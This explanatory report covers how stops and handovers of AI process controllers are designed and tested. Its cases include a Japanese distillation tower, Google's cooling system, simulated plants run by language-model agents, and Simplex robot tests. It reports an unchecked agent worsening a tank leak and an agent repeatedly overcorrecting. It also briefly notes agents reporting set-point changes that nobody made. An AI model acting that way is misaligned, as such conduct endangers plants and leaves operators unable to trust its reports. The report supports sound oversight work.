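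Perez is more convincing about what happens after a stop. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, within days of its second crash, and let each aircraft fly again only after specified repairs. At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, firefighters shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train, which also cut off the air supply to the train's brakes. The train later rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Regulators responded with rules on how crews must secure a stopped train. The AI Act has no comparable rules for a plant whose AI controller has just halted.

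It is easier to give whoever sees a hazard the right to stop an AI controller than the right to shut down a whole plant. A needless handover does little harm, so a company can let any operator switch the reactor to its fallback without asking permission, while the qualified operator in charge decides on a shutdown. The company can also avoid most of the divided control that worries Perez by routing every command through the conventional controller. Its own operators can then block the AI there, even if the model runs on a supplier's computers and the supplier doesn't respond.

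## What have deployments and experiments shown, and how are stop conditions tested?

Operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, have been able to stop an AI controller since it first began controlling two valves there in January 2022. The plant, which now belongs to ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The controller has a long and apparently good record, but the accounts of it contain almost nothing about stops.

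### Four years on a distillation tower

The AI controller runs a tower that separates butadiene from other hydrocarbons. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Attempts to automate the job with feedback loops or advanced process control had failed.

The control-system supplier Yokogawa and the plant's owner at the time, JSR, built a simulator of the tower and used it to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a score. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked the model against live data and past operating data, including periods with problems. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that for six months, operators reviewed the model's advice and manually entered the settings they accepted.

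From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model controlled the valves itself for 35 days with no manual takeover and no substandard product. Over the following year, it worked across a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. An ENEOS manager said at a 2026 conference that it had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. Fixed limits, alarms and interlocks stayed active throughout, and operators could return to conventional control.

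Yokogawa sponsored the article and hosted the conference. Neither the article nor Yokogawa's accounts say how often the AI has been stopped since the field test, or how many of those stops were false. Yokogawa mentions planned responses to an AI malfunction but doesn't describe them.

The 35 days without a takeover show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of takeovers is below about 31 a year. They provide no evidence about the handover, because none took place. Four years of routine use would be much stronger evidence, but "model-related problems" may not include stops caused by a sensor or the network. The record also covers more than one model, since a revised version came into use in April 2022.

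In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that during the 35 days, operators called his mobile phone several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The count of zero takeovers leaves out these times when operators considered one. Having to ask permission also delays a takeover. That may not matter on a tower that people used to adjust every 15 minutes, but in the example reactor an operator could have only 3.5 minutes to understand a fault and act.

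The operators have since become comfortable with the AI, and staff now put its reliability at "100%". Their trust is understandable after four good years, but it makes automation bias more likely, and some operators may by now have had little practice at moving the two valves themselves.

### Google's cooling system in 2018

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the safeguards around an AI controller for a Google data centre. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It chose the most efficient action that met its safety constraints and sent it from the cloud to the data centre.

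The system had eight safety mechanisms. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked each remaining action against fixed constraints twice, once in the cloud and once in the local control system. It also monitored those constraints continuously and maintained constant communication between the cloud and the plant. If the AI violated a constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, making the transfer smoothly to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules served as the backup, and a human override took priority over any AI action.

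The local check matters most here because the AI ran on a distant computer. Most of the list would also suit the example reactor. The exception is the neutral state, because a reactor full of reacting material may not have one.

Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when autonomous control began and about 30% better nine months later. Google had kept the AI within a narrow operating range and planned to widen it. Gamble and Gao don't say how often the automatic failover acted, whether it acted needlessly, or how the cooling behaved afterwards. Their account dates from the system's first months, so it is useful as a description of a design but weak evidence about AI controllers today.

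### Language-model agents on a simulated plant

Simulations can include faults that companies want to avoid in real plants. Vyas and Mercangöz tested language-model agents on OperAItor, a simulated plant in which a reactor feeds a distillation column. Six of its 11 interlocks also stop the plant. The 20 scenarios included failed pumps, a leaking tank, a biased pressure sensor and lost cooling, some of them in combination. Without agents, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

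The agents could change set-points, alter production or start a spare pump. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking a proposed action before the plant carried it out: a check only that the command was valid, review by a second call to the same language model, a 30-minute simulation, fixed rules about evidence and procedure, and those rules plus a simulation. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

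| Language model | No further check | Second call | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding on new alarms | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

All the agents did better than no agent, and no method of checking was always best. Asking the same model to review its own proposal was the least convincing method, and twice it led to more stops than no review. But the differences are small, and each combination ran only once per scenario. In the first row, for example, stops fell from nine to five. Even if only four scenarios changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

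The comparison with no agent also favors the agents, because the simulation did not start a spare pump automatically when a pump failed. Many real plants do this with simple logic. Starting a spare could resolve four of the scenarios and help in at least four others, so a fixed rule might have prevented up to eight of the 18 stops.

Some agents made things worse. In one scenario, the tank that collects condensed liquid was leaking, and an agent whose actions nobody checked lowered the tank's level set-point. The plant therefore drew out even more liquid and stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, instead of 36. In another, an agent kept cutting production and changing the pressure set-point in response to a faulty vent, and the plant tripped after the fault had already ended. A sensible stop condition there would have been a limit on how many corrections the agent could make before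 a person reviewed them.

Stops are also an imperfect measure of safety. A run that activated one of the five other interlocks and then recovered could count as a success, while a simulation that crashed counted as a stop. In the four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated kept the plant within its limits. If an agent had recognised this early and correctly called for an orderly shutdown, its score would still have included a plant stop.

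The delay is a more serious problem, because the simulation paused while the agents processed each decision. The plant tripped about 7 minutes after the failure of the pump that returns liquid to the column. In a separate test, the monitor needed 2 minutes to confirm this fault, which would leave about 5 minutes to respond. GPT-5 nano with fixed rules took 28 seconds per decision on average. But Qwen3 and Mistral took between 5.6 and 6.8 minutes when the check included a simulation, so on a running plant their answer would typically have come after the trip.

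### Handing over when the agents find no plan

Vyas and colleagues tested agents on simulated fault recovery in a mixing unit and a stirred reactor. The agents had five new attempts to find an acceptable set-point for the reactor before a fixed fallback took over. The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small language models and told the agents what the fault was.

On the mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with a fault, and GPT-4o-mini in 41. The paper's totals of 60 and 51 probably include ten runs without a fault. On the reactor, the scores were 28 and 23 out of 30. The largest gap came when the cooling valve stuck almost closed. GPT-4.1-mini handled this fault in all ten runs, and GPT-4o-mini in only four. Runs took between 33 and 52 seconds on average, which would be fast enough for the example reactor but too slow for a process that becomes dangerous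 in 20 seconds.

GPT-4o-mini never left out equipment that the mixing unit needed. Its mistakes with that unit were switching on extra equipment, such as a pump that the plan had ruled out because it was worn. Fixed logic can easily block these errors by accepting only the equipment that the chosen plan allows.

Vyas and colleagues counted every reactor run that ended in the fallback as a failure, even though the plant might have kept running. That makes sense for judging the language model, but those runs are the most relevant ones for judging a stop condition, and the results would be more useful if they included the reactor's temperature after each handover. The study compares the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether a conventional recovery program would have done as well.

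### A pendulum and a rover

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested handovers on real machines. They ran a neural network and a simpler fallback on the same computer, in two compartments that software kept separate. The Simplex monitor ran alongside the fallback.

The first machine was a pendulum that had to be balanced upright. The monitor calculated an instability index from the pendulum's position and speed. An index of 1 marked the edge of the region from which the fallback could certainly recover. At 1, the monitor switched control from the neural network to the fallback, and it switched back only when the index had fallen to 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard enough, the network began to lose control, the monitor switched, and the fallback rebalanced the pendulum. The monitor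 also checked that the network's output was recent.

The control loop ran every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest trip through the neural network and back took 3.976 milliseconds, 0.6% under the deadline. If each measurement came from one cycle, the test covered only 40 seconds of operation, and a longer one might well have included a missed deadline.

The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove down a 20-metre corridor using laser distance measurements. As it approached an obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre a second, and finally stopped it. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds. At its top speed of 3 metres a second, the rover would travel 30 centimetres in that time before it began to brake.

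In normal runs the network never commanded a speed above 1 metre a second, so neither speed limit was triggered and these runs could not show whether the limits worked. The researchers therefore tested them by driving the rover at a wall at nearly full speed and by simulating an attack that doubled the network's output. In the simulated attack, the fallback slowed the rover in the curves, and it still reached the end of the corridor.

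Nesti and colleagues recorded no false stops or missed obstacles, and they describe no collisions. But they don't give the number of runs or a success rate, and they didn't compare their results with those of the network driving alone. They also reduced the side distances because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide, a compromise that chemical plants also face when setting timeouts.

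### Six ways to test a stop condition

The easiest test is to replay a year of plant records through the stop conditions and count how often they would have acted. If the example reactor's records produce 15 false stops, the true rate is probably between 8 and 25 a year. The records have to be raw, because engineers can't test a trigger for missing inputs on data whose gaps have already been filled. Replay can't show what would have happened after a stop, since the recorded process was responding to whatever controller was running at the time. For language-model agents, Vyas and colleagues recommend in their tutorial replaying a set of recorded faults at every model update and accepting the new version only if fixed checks approve its actions, regardless of its wording.

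In a simulation, the process responds to each change, so engineers can cut off the coolant a thousand times and measure how hot the reactor gets. The result depends on their assumptions, which they should vary deliberately. For example, the reactor peaks at 96 °C if the coolant takes 4 minutes to work, but if the coolant takes 6 minutes, the reactor peaks at 100 °C, the temperature at which the interlock acts. Measuring the real response time is more useful than running many simulations with the wrong one.

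In fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose. They might freeze a reading, swap two sensor names, load last year's model or discard an acknowledgement. The fault should start where it would in real life. Marking a reading as bad in the software tests only the response to that mark, whereas unplugging the transmitter also tests whether the reading gets marked as bad.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the plant's real controllers, network equipment and operator screens to a simulated process. It reveals delays that don't show up in a simulation on one computer. Engineers can also reproduce a flood of network data like the one at Browns Ferry, or send the controller a fault current of 3.75 mA to check whether it mistakes the signal for a reading of −3 °C.

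The AI controller and its stop conditions can then run in the real plant without controlling it. They read live data and log what they would have done while conventional control runs the process. This test costs little but takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that false stops occur fewer than four times a year, it must run for nine months without one, or about 14 months with only one. It also covers only the conditions that occur under conventional control. If the AI controller would have moved the reactor to 85 °C but conventional control did not, the test will not show how the stop conditions behave at that temperature.

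Finally, engineers should withdraw the AI controller's authority at random moments, first with simulated equipment and then, cautiously, in the plant. Suppose switching coolant pumps takes 4 minutes, and for 10 seconds of that time a stop would leave both valves closed. A random withdrawal during the switch has about a 4% chance of hitting those 10 seconds, so engineers need 71 trials for a 95% chance of finding the flaw. If they know the sequence, they can test each step directly in far fewer trials, so random trials are for finding gaps that nobody knew about.

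Testing at moments chosen at random from the whole week would be wasteful. Suppose the AI controller spends 15 minutes a week warming a cold mixture with a low coolant flow, and holding the flow at that setting after withdrawing the controller would be dangerous. Engineers would need about 2,000 randomly timed withdrawals to have a 95% chance of hitting that period. They should therefore concentrate the trials on restarts, feed changes and half-finished sequences.

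Whatever the method, a test passes only if the AI controller loses authority, no old command takes effect afterwards, the reactor stays below a set temperature, and the controller stays off until a person restores it.

### What 300 tests without a failure prove

Suppose a stop condition passes 300 tests in a row. If its true probability of failing is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

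> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

Three hundred tests without a failure show that a stop condition fails less than about 1% of the time. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one of the 300 tests fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

By the same formula, GPT-4.1-mini's ten successes out of ten with a stuck cooling valve are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Even a perfect score in all 20 OperAItor scenarios, which no agent achieved, would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on similar faults.

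Making the tests independent is difficult. A fixed program that passes a test once will pass the identical test every time, so running it 300 times provides no more evidence than running it once. If 300 passed tests are 30 different situations repeated ten times each, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 9.5%. The situations also have to resemble those that will occur in the plant. Tests with clean sensor failures at 80 °C provide little evidence about a sensor that drifts during a restart.

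A 1% failure rate may be good enough for a stop condition backed by a sound interlock. If the reactor needs the stop five times a year, the stop fails about once in 20 years. With an independent interlock that fails one time in a hundred, the reactor would overheat from this cause about once in 2,000 years. But the same 300 tests can't establish the interlock's reliability, and the calculation doesn't hold if the stop condition and the interlock share a thermometer, because one fault could then disable both.

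Few plants could run all 300 tests on the real process. At one a day, they would take ten months, and at the assumed $2,000 per needless handover, they would cost $600,000. On simulated equipment, at 15 minutes each, they would take 75 hours and could run overnight. It makes sense to simulate nearly all of them and use perhaps a dozen handovers in the plant to check the simulation.

If the stop condition sits outside the AI model, most of these results remain valid after engineers retrain the model. For example, a watchdog detects a lost heartbeat in the same way whichever version of the model was sending it. Engineers have to repeat in full any tests that depend on the model's behaviour, such as its response to a filled gap or the settings it leaves behind at a handover.

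### How much carries over from simulation to a plant?

Failures in OperAItor's tests are more likely than successes to recur in a real plant. Its simulated check used an exact copy of the plant, the interlocks always received the true temperature and pressure, and the clock stopped while the agents decided. An agent that failed under those conditions by draining a leaking tank would probably do no better with worse information and less time, but one that succeeded might have done so only because of conditions that no real plant offers.

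Test results for the stop logic carry over well to the plant if it runs the same program. For example, a version mismatch that blocks every command in simulation should also do so in the plant. Timing results carry over only if the test used the real network and controllers. The response of the process has to be measured in the plant itself, and again as pipes foul and valves wear.

Simulations are worst at predicting human behaviour, and none would have predicted that operators at Yokkaichi would phone to ask for permission. The agents on the Korean air-handling plant reported set-point changes that nobody had made, which also shows why engineers need to test on working equipment with its ordinary logs.

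It is just as uncertain whether results from one plant apply to another. The butadiene tower is slow, and people had run it by hand for years, so there was a proven way to continue without the AI. A pendulum needs its fallback within milliseconds, but nobody is hurt if it drops. Neither resembles a reactor that can run away in 15 minutes. Both cases support the general design, in which simple equipment outside the model can take over, but they can't be used to set the stop thresholds for such a reactor.

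### What operators should publish

A company can report years of successful operation without revealing whether its stop conditions work. The table shows a more useful annual record, using invented figures for the example reactor.

| Measurement | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Time in control, by model version | 6,100 hours on version 3 and 2,300 on version 4 |
| Stops, by trigger | 18, of which 3 were justified |
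| Missed stops | 1 stuck thermometer, found only at its yearly calibration |
| Time from fault to working fallback | Usually 2 minutes, at most 6 |
| Highest temperature after a handover | 91 °C |
| Demands on the interlock | 1, the same as in the last year of conventional control |
| Overrides | 2.1% of actions, including 3 for safety |
| Tests | 300 with simulated equipment, 1 failed; 12 in the plant, none failed |

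Missed stops are the hardest to count because someone has to look for them. Engineers can compare each calibration, repair and process upset with the log to check whether a trigger should have acted. If a plant reports no missed stops for several years, its stop conditions may work very well or its staff may not be looking for failures, so the report should also explain how they searched.

The entries need to give the hours of control along with the number of stops. Operators at another plant can compare their own rate with eighteen stops in 8,400 hours, but not with "few interruptions". Companies should also publish their definition of a false stop, since a handover at 88 °C might be a nuisance at one plant and a success at another.

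It would help a lot to know how often the AI controlling the Yokkaichi tower has been stopped since 2022, why, and how far the liquid level moved afterwards. ENEOS probably has this information, because control systems normally log changes of control mode and keep a history of levels.
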